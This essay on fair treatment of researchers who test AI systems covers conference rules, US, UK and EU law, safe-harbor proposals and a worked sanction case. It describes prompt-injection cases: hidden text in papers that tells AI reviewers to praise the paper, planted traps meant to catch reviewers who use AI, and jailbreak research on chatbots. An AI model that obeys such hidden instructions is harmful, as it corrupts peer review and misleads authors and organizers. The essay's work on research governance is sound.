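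The same study found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. This weakens the argument that AI use was corrupting the results, although so many reviewers broke the rules that the experiment could not reliably compare reviews with and without AI. The better justification for the penalties is that these reviewers broke a promise. But their co-authors had made no such promise, and many lost a paper anyway. The Linux developers' ban on the whole University of Minnesota also punished people who had done nothing wrong.

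In 2026, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who breached confidentiality by uploading the papers to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, complained that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called it a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, said he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything, because people were tired of reviews pasted from AI tools.

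Auer's experience is better evidence against the method than his complaint about trust. He sometimes converts papers to Word files, which revealed the hidden text. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the first paper, then changed his mind when he found similar text in a second. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalize the paper, but a reviewer who never asked could have caused an innocent author's paper to be rejected.

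The organizers could avoid this by announcing in advance that they may hide text in papers. They would lose some of the surprise, but perhaps not much, since ICML's trap was publicly known for almost the entire review period and still caught hundreds of people.

### When is "I was raising awareness" credible?

An author caught with hidden instructions can always claim to have been testing the reviewers. Lin sensibly points out that a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by telling the AI to review a completely different paper. The authors Lin identified asked for praise instead. Lin calls this "Schrödinger's misconduct" because the author gets a good review if nobody notices the instruction, and describes it as an ethical test if somebody does.

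Suppose Ana and Ben each submit a paper containing a hidden instruction to any AI used to review it. Ana's instruction asks the AI to use the word "marigold". Before submitting, she sends her university's research integrity office a one-page plan and promises to tell the conference what happened within a week of getting her reviews. Ben's instruction asks for a high score, and he tells nobody. Three days later, a reviewer finds both instructions, and Ana and Ben both say they were raising awareness.

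Ana's claim is much easier to believe, partly because she recorded her purpose beforehand and gave the plan to somebody else. If she had kept it to herself, she could have produced it when caught and thrown it away if the trick worked. A researcher without a university could send the plan to a journalist or a body such as CERT/CC.

She also had little to gain from the attack itself. Requiring researchers to gain nothing would be too strict, since almost every researcher gains something from a successful study, if only a publication. The test is whether the benefit depends on nobody finding out. Hacktron earned its bounty by telling OpenAI about the break-in, whereas Ben benefits only as long as the conference doesn't find out.

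Ana had also committed to reporting the result, even if it was dull. Nikkei found the 17 preprints and Brown found the text in the figure, so in both cases the public learned of the attack from someone other than the authors. An author might reply that a report was on its way, and that could occasionally be true, but it is hard to believe months later, when the paper has been accepted and the author has still said nothing.

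By this standard, the Waseda professor's defense is weak, at least as Nikkei reported it. The professor did not point to any earlier record or report, and the instruction favored the paper. The ICML organizers have a much stronger defense, because their phrases favored nobody and they published the method and the results.

A sincere motive does not by itself make an act acceptable. Ana's trap would probably have been fine at ICML in 2025, when the organizers accepted hidden text meant to detect AI, but she could be penalized under the 2026 rule, which forbids authors "any attempts at prompt injection". The Zurich researchers probably did want to warn the public about AI persuasion, but they deceived people who had come to a forum to talk honestly. A credible motive is a good reason to reduce a penalty, especially when the harm was small, but researchers still need permission.

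### Do scholars owe the accused a fairer hearing than platforms do?

There is a strong case that conference sanctions threaten academic freedom. A conference that finds misconduct is judging a scholar's honesty, and other scholars may act on that judgment, whereas OpenAI is making a decision about a customer when it closes an account. ICML collects the names of people who break its ethical rules and may share them with other conferences and journals that ask. A young researcher could lose opportunities for years without knowing who has seen the list.

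Scholars also have fewer excuses for vague rules, since they write the rules for their own profession. One author, quoted by Philosophy News, had a paper rejected for "scientific misconduct" over a hidden instruction that the conference's policies did not explicitly forbid. The author hadn't realized it was a problem and hadn't asked the co-authors before adding it. A first offense under an unwritten rule is a poor reason for a severe penalty, though the conference could reasonably reply that nobody needs a rule to know that manipulating a reviewer is wrong.

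A separate NeurIPS decision in 2026, about AI-written papers rather than hidden instructions, shows how procedures can go wrong. The track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required that people write most of the text. NeurIPS (2026) reported that the organizers checked submissions with a commercial AI detector, rejected 178 papers without a normal right of appeal, and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rule. That put almost a third of the submissions at risk.

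The 123 papers scored at least 0.8 but below 0.9 on the detector's scale. However, the organizers rejected 22 papers with scores as low as 0.5, without appeal, because the authors had said they did not use AI or had left the question blank. This makes sense if the detector is right, since a false denial is worse than an honest mistake. If it is wrong, an author who truthfully denied using AI has the greatest need for an appeal, yet is treated worse than one who admitted using it.

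The opposing argument is that platforms, not conferences, owe people better procedures, mainly because platforms have more resources and their bans can do more harm. Volunteers run these conferences, and ICML received more than 24,000 papers. If three people had spent two hours each on a hearing for each of the 398 reviewers, the hearings would have taken about 2,400 hours of work, just as the organizers needed to replace the deleted reviews. A rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere within months. Someone who loses a Google account may lose years of email, and Google can afford far more reviewers than a conference can.

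How much process a researcher gets should depend more on the size of the penalty than on the type of organization. If ICML rejects a single paper on nearly certain evidence, showing the author the evidence and allowing a few days for a written reply could be enough. Before it puts a researcher's name on a list for other institutions, it should offer something closer to the AAUP's standard for dismissals, with written charges and a chance to answer them. The person who set the trap should not decide the case. ICML's rules allow its integrity chair to investigate suspected violations, and in 2026 that chair was Shah, who had run the trap. A platform that permanently closes an account should meet much the same standard, and the AI companies that decide appeals against their own bans don't meet it.

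### What a university owes its staff

A university cannot order a company to restore an account, but it can avoid making the company's penalty worse. A company's complaint is an accusation, so the university should not discipline anyone or withdraw a paper merely because it received one. If the complaint alleges real misconduct, the university should investigate it under its own rules. Under the AAUP's comments on dismissals, suspending a professor during the proceedings is justified only if there is a threat of immediate harm, and the suspension should normally be with pay.

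Academic freedom doesn't require a university to defend every experiment. The University of Minnesota was right to stop the Linux study while it investigated. A university can halt a project that is harming people without punishing the researcher for an embarrassing conclusion, and giving its reasons in writing makes it easier to keep the two separate.

Researchers under threat also need their own lawyer. A university's lawyers represent the university, which may prefer a quiet settlement or hope for a donation from the company making the threat. The Knight Institute and a private law firm represented Edelson and McCoy "in their personal capacities", but not every researcher can count on such help. A university that approved a project should therefore pay for independent legal advice if the project leads to a threat, and keep officials who raise money from the company out of its decisions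 about the case.

Students need help most and may have the least formal protection. The AAUP's comments extend academic freedom to teaching assistants, but it is less clear whether they cover a doctoral student who does not teach. The university could state in its rules that students doing approved research have the same protection as staff. If a student's thesis depends on a model and the company closes the account, the supervisor can ask the company for a review, help move the experiments to an open-weight model, and arrange funding for the extra months this takes.

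## What protection do laws and company promises give researchers?

Several laws, official policies and company promises now make it less likely that a company will sue a researcher or that a prosecutor will bring charges. Very few of them help a researcher recover a closed account. A university can pay for a researcher's lawyer, but it can't prevent a lawsuit or criminal charges.

### Hacking law in the United States

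The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US hacking law, bars people from accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access they have. The government can prosecute offenders, and victims can sue them. For years, some courts held that people exceeded their access if they broke an employer's or a website's rules. On that reading, jailbreaking a chatbot could be a federal crime simply because the company's terms forbid it.

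The Supreme Court read the Act much more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, though not for that purpose. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the Act. The majority described a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as particular files or folders. Their reasons for using the open parts do not matter.

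A researcher who types a jailbreak into a personal ChatGPT account is using a part of the system open to every customer, so the access appears to be allowed. Hacktron's researchers entered a closed area when they took over OpenAI employees' accounts. Prompt injection is harder to classify. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant hand over another customer's files, the researcher has reached a closed area, but only by getting the company's own software to retrieve the files.

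In a footnote, the Court left open whether a written rule can bar access to part of a computer or whether only a technical barrier can. An AI company could therefore still argue that its terms or its safety filter barred a researcher's access. This argument seems weak for an ordinary jailbreak, because a filter limits what a model will write, not which parts of a computer the user can enter. But companies sometimes describe testing as hacking. Longpre and colleagues point out that when OpenAI tried to have The New York Times' copyright lawsuit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

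In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer only to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and must use the results "primarily to promote security or safety". Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify. The department also said breaking an access rule in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify charges.

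The policy is a promise by one department, which can withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It also covers only security flaws, and a jailbreak that produces hate speech or bad medical advice may not count as one. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to include any behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

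### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

US copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, and one exemption already covers security research.

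In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Others wanted the Copyright Office to go further. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the security exemption to be extended to AI safety, and HackerOne cites this request, among other recommendations, in support of its own policy.

The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the research was important but found that Section 1201 was not blocking it. Researchers had complained mainly about losing accounts and about other limits that companies place on their services, and an exemption from Section 1201 would not have removed those limits. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

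Her main point is hard to fault, since no copyright exemption can make OpenAI reopen an account. But the refusal leaves some legal uncertainty for researchers, because a company could still claim that its filter is an access control and that a jailbreak circumvents it. Deliberate violations for private financial gain can be criminal, which might worry someone who tests models for bug bounties. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

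### What state AI laws leave out

State legislators have focused on the companies that build AI. In August 2026, the advocacy group disclose.io reviewed ten frontier AI bills from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) concludes that none of the ten makes a researcher liable for anything, but none contains a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

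The bills could still affect researchers indirectly, because most of them require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. Michigan's bill covers any attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and its description of the risk does not distinguish a criminal from a tester hired by the system's owner. A developer that must document how it prevents such attacks has one more reason to refuse the tester's request.

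These bills are about disasters. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorized test comes near that. disclose.io accepts this but expects developers to restrict any ability that could in theory lead to a disaster, including abilities that testers use every day. It labels this an inference and acknowledges that the companies were refusing such requests before legislators drafted the bills, so nobody can yet say how much difference the laws make.

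California, Illinois and New York use narrower wording that covers attacks by a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This excludes tests that a person directs, but it may still cover an AI agent that carries out an authorized test on its own. Connecticut uses similar wording but also defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization, so an authorized test doesn't count as an attack. disclose.io recommends this definition to other states. However, the definition only keeps the test out of the developer's risk plan, and the developer can still treat the test as misuse and ban the tester.

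These findings concern people who use a model to test other systems. People who attack the model itself seem to get no more protection from the bills, which regulate developers and do not change the terms of service.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, has no specific defense for good-faith research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026, members of Parliament withdrew two proposed clauses on the subject after ministers reassured them about the government's direction, according to the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform. In May, the government included the reform in its legislative program but did not publish a draft, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield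 security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*.

A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported leaked details from people briefed on the plans. The defense would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, so they could not confirm that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people have that accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 cybersecurity workers.

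Such a defense would give almost no protection to people who attack AI systems. Nobody can discover a jailbreak by scanning, and a researcher who had to stop at the first sign of a weakness could not measure how often an attack works. The plans also require accredited people to run the tests personally and do not address whether an AI agent may run them on their behalf. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, warned that tying protection to credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

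The government reportedly fears that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover, and the Home Office says it is still refining the proposal. In July, the government expected to make the change through a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. Until the law changes, researchers must rely on prosecutors' judgment. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation told The Record that a senior police officer said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. An insurer or employer is unlikely to accept that assurance as a guarantee.

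The campaign published a report in April arguing that Britain had fallen behind other countries, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026). British companies say the law is less restrictive in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium, and that none of these countries has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. Germany is a doubtful example, because a court there fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a leak of customer data.

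Belgium gives much clearer protection. Since 2023, its law has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission if they intend no harm, do only what is needed to confirm the flaw, and promptly report it to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. Researchers who meet these conditions are fairly safe, but they can't publish without the center's consent. Portugal's similar exemption, adopted in December 2025, doesn't cover methods such as phishing or overloading a system. Dutch prosecutors instead follow guidelines and consider whether the researcher served the public interest, acted proportionately and could have used a less intrusive method.

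All of these rules were written for ordinary computer flaws, and a court might not accept that a chatbot's willingness to discuss weapons is a vulnerability. They also restrain the state, so they don't stop a company from banning a researcher's account.

### What the Digital Services Act gives a banned user

The EU's Digital Services Act is unusual because it gives users rights against the company that penalizes them. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service removes material or suspends an account for breaking the law or its own terms, it must give the user a specific explanation that covers the facts, the rule, how the user broke it, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision.

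Online platforms, which also make users' material available to the public, have further duties. Article 20 requires them to give users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, so software cannot decide alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the platform, but the user can still go to court.

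| Who imposes the penalty | Must it explain? | Internal appeal? | Outside dispute body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large code host, model host or social platform | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not binding |
| Platform with under 50 staff and low turnover | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| AI company, for a private chatbot account | Arguably | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| Conference that rejects a paper | No | Not required | Not required |

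A banned researcher's rights depend on the kind of service, and they are weakest for chatbot accounts, which researchers may need most. A chatbot that saves conversations and files is arguably a hosting service, which would entitle a banned user to an explanation. But appeal rights belong to users of online platforms, and a chatbot is probably not one because private conversations do not reach the public. Treating ChatGPT as a search engine would not give its users appeal rights either.

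The Act would help much more with a ban from GitHub. GitHub gave no public reason for removing Nightmare-Eclipse's account, but it would have to give a user in the EU a private explanation and a chance to appeal. A researcher in Ohio has no such rights, even if GitHub applies the same rule to both.

A researcher can be safe from prosecution and lawsuits and still lose access to their account. Suppose a Belgian student finds a flaw in a chatbot, follows the national rules and reports it. The prosecutor has no case and the company decides not to sue, but the student is still locked out if the company's filter has closed the account.

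### The safe harbor proposal, clause by clause

In March 2024, after several companies had suspended researchers' accounts, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily close this gap with a legal safe harbor, which would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers' accounts. Both would cover tests for any behavior a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and copied images as well as security flaws.

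| Promise | What the company would commit to | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Make no claim under Section 1201 for getting around its technical protections | Removes most of the copyright risk |
| Legal | Treat the research as authorized under US and state hacking laws | Undercuts a claim of unauthorized access |
| Legal | Waive any terms that forbid the research, for that research only | Prevents a suit for breach of contract |
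| Legal | Make it known that the work was in good faith if somebody else sues | Gives the researcher a useful witness |
| Technical | Never limit research because it may hurt the company's interests | Rules out bans for embarrassing results |
| Technical | Offer an access program with independent, open and timely review | Lets a researcher get approval in advance |
| Technical | Provide an open appeals process for restricted accounts | Gives a banned researcher a hearing |
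| Technical | Restore accounts it has penalized for good-faith research | Reverses the harm |

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company lists as open to testing. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt a service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

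These duties exclude some capable and well-intentioned people. Hacktron would not have qualified, because OpenAI's forum was outside the program and the team continued after sending its report. The proposal protects only coordinated disclosure, so full disclosure, such as publishing a working jailbreak on the first day, would remain as risky as before.

The most important condition is that a company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues insist on this because a company could otherwise withdraw its promise from anyone who embarrassed it. They also admit that no company can promise immunity from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to make a model produce certain images, even to test its safeguards, and only a government can create an exception.

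A 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues), proposed combining the legal safe harbor with a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form and follow common rules of engagement. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue the people who sent them, and a shared system would pass each report to everyone affected. This addresses a practical weakness of the earlier plan, because a duty to report promptly is hard to meet if the company has no place to report a jailbreak.

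In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues mainly discuss professional auditors, who would check a company's safety claims using confidential information about its models and staff. They want governments and developers to protect good-faith research and auditing, but only if auditors follow established best practices and the protection does not create a "liability gap". If nobody could sue an auditor who carelessly approved a dangerous model, the people harmed might have no one to hold responsible. This worry applies much less to independent researchers, because an outsider who jailbreaks a chatbot has not vouched for anything.

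### Which companies have adopted these protections?

After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, and before it was public, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research at the time, and both kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had no formal safe harbor, but its usage policy permitted adversarial attacks as long as users reported any harmful output immediately.

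Companies made little progress over the next year. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies in late 2026 also forbade most unapproved attacks on their models, which is hard to reconcile with a technical safe harbor. If OpenAI's 2024 legal promise still stands, an academic could be safe from a lawsuit over an experiment but still lose their account for it, because OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing".

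The bug bounty platform HackerOne has done the most to standardize legal protection. On January 20, 2026, it introduced a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that do so promise to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, not take legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else takes action against them (HackerOne, 2026). The safe harbor covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which older policies often left out. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy.

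Under HackerOne's AI safe harbor, a company cannot decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it cannot remove the protection retroactively. That would matter to researchers like those who found flaws in Voatz's voting app, after which Voatz withdrew its legal protections. Once a company has adopted the safe harbor, only a HackerOne account manager can switch it off, so an executive cannot quickly withdraw it in anger.

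HackerOne's safe harbor is still a legal one. Its guidance does not mention account bans, and a "limited exemption" from the terms may not prevent one. The safe harbor also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a student tests a travel assistant, the company that sells it can authorize the test, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the company that supplies the underlying model. Adopting the safe harbor also does not open more products to testing.

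HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor, which covers ordinary software, by default in every new program, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. Researchers can check whether a company has adopted it by looking for a badge on its program page.

IBM (2025) closely follows the Justice Department's definition of good faith but requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". A hostile lawyer could argue that an accurate but embarrassing report harms IBM. GitHub is more generous in its bug bounty, promising not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations and giving participants a limited exemption from its site policies. The exemption comes closer to protecting a researcher's account, but it covers only research on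 GitHub's own products, so it would not have protected someone who used GitHub to publish exploits for Windows.

### What stops attackers from claiming the protection?

Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. For lawsuits, Longpre and colleagues argue that a court can decide afterward whether someone followed the rules that protection depends on, so a thief who stole customers' data would not be protected by calling it "research". The argument comes from Abdo and colleagues, who in 2022 proposed a similar safe harbor for research on social media and thought it should depend on what people do rather than who they are.

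That answer works less well for accounts, because a company closes an account partly to stop ongoing harm, and a court decision two years later would come too late. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that independent bodies, such as universities or nonprofits, vet their own researchers in advance. Each body would give its researchers access keys that the company could trace, and would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as a go-between for researchers using Meta's data. The National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power with researchers, would help choose these bodies so that companies couldn't pick only friendly ones.

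One proposal would combine registration with later review. A researcher would file a plan listing the people involved, the sensitive subjects and the dates. If a filter flagged the account, the company would check that the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, has kept to the plan and has followed the disclosure rules. The company could suspend unregistered accounts as usual, but registered researchers could appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in about 30 days.

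Registration could protect many researchers while letting few malicious users keep access. In the earlier example, a filter banned 300 of a service's 500 researchers and 900 of its 1,000 malicious users. Suppose 400 of the researchers register, and 20 of the malicious users register with a false affiliation. If the company reviews registered accounts before banning them, 240 researchers who would have been banned keep their access during the review, as do 18 malicious users. Appeals after the ban also restored access for 240 researchers, but they let 90 malicious users back in. If 100 malicious users registered, 90 would keep their access during the review, the same number as with appeals, so the company has to check affiliations reasonably well.

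The main problem with registration is that it favors people backed by an institution. Reid Southen, who helped write the 2024 proposal, is an artist and might not meet its first criterion. Britain's plan to protect about 300 accredited people is an extreme version of the same idea. Registration also gives the company advance notice of a critical study, so the company could quietly train its model on the announced subject and then report that the weakness had never been serious.

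A nonprofit could reduce both problems by registering independent researchers and keeping their plans sealed until a filter flags an account. It would judge applicants by their plan and past conduct, not their job. HackerOne similarly tells researchers and companies that disagree about good faith to consult accepted best practices, but it does not say who decides if they still disagree, and a safe harbor needs someone to make that decision.

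### A fair sanction procedure, applied to one case

Even a good safe harbor will not cover everyone, and companies will sometimes have to punish real misconduct. A fair procedure for doing so has seven parts: a stated rule, notice to the researcher, human review, a decision by someone other than the affected company, a proportionate penalty, punishment only for the individuals responsible, and an appeal.

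Nadia, a freelance researcher in Porto, suspects that a hosted model called Heron gives dangerous advice about medicines when a question mixes two languages. She registers a plan with a nonprofit and sends 900 prompts from her own account. She also sends 30 prompts to a pharmacy's public chatbot, which runs on Heron, without asking the pharmacy. Her co-author Emil analyzes the results. Ninety days after reporting the problem, she publishes the failure rate but not the prompts. Heron's maker flags her account the same afternoon and considers a permanent ban.

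The company first has to point to a rule that existed when the researcher ran the tests. A ban on "unsafe use" would be too vague, because she could not have known whether it covered her work. Heron's terms permit the 900 prompts because registered researchers may test the model through their own accounts. They forbid the other 30 because those tested a customer's product without the customer's consent.

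The company then notifies Nadia that an automated filter flagged her 30 prompts, and gives her the rule and the dates of the prompts. She has seven days to reply. Meanwhile, the company blocks only her medical questions. If she had been copying patients' records, it could reasonably have cut off all her access first and explained an hour later.

An employee who understands security testing reads the prompts, the registered plan and Nadia's reply. In the reply, Nadia admits to the pharmacy test and says she wanted to know whether the pharmacy's own filter would help. At 20 minutes per case, one person could review all 1,699 accounts that the filter banned in the earlier example in about 566 hours, or 14 working weeks. If a much larger service can't review every case this way, it could reserve the full review for long bans and for people who say they were doing research.

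The employee can decide on a short restriction, but a panel of three outsiders decides whether to impose a permanent ban, because Nadia has just embarrassed the company. The company helps fund the panel but does not choose its members for each case. The pharmacy gives evidence but has no vote, since it is also an injured party.

The panel considers how much harm Nadia did. The pharmacy's staff spent two hours investigating strange conversations, and she saw no customer's data. A permanent ban would end three unrelated projects. The panel instead orders a ten-day suspension, lets her download her files, and tells her to send the pharmacy her results. If she tests another business's chatbot without permission, she can expect a much longer suspension.

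Emil keeps his account because he did not plan or run the pharmacy test and learned of it from the draft. The panel would have treated him differently if he had written those 30 prompts and asked Nadia to send them. Being her coauthor or working for the same university or company is not an offense.

Nadia appeals to someone who took no part in the first decision. A 30-day appeal would come too late to prevent a ten-day suspension, so the suspension does not start until the appeal is over, as long as she leaves the pharmacy alone. She produces new evidence that a reader sent 18 of the 30 prompts, having copied her experiment after seeing a conference talk. The reviewer agrees that she sent the other 12 without permission, but reduces the penalty to a warning and has the company correct its records.
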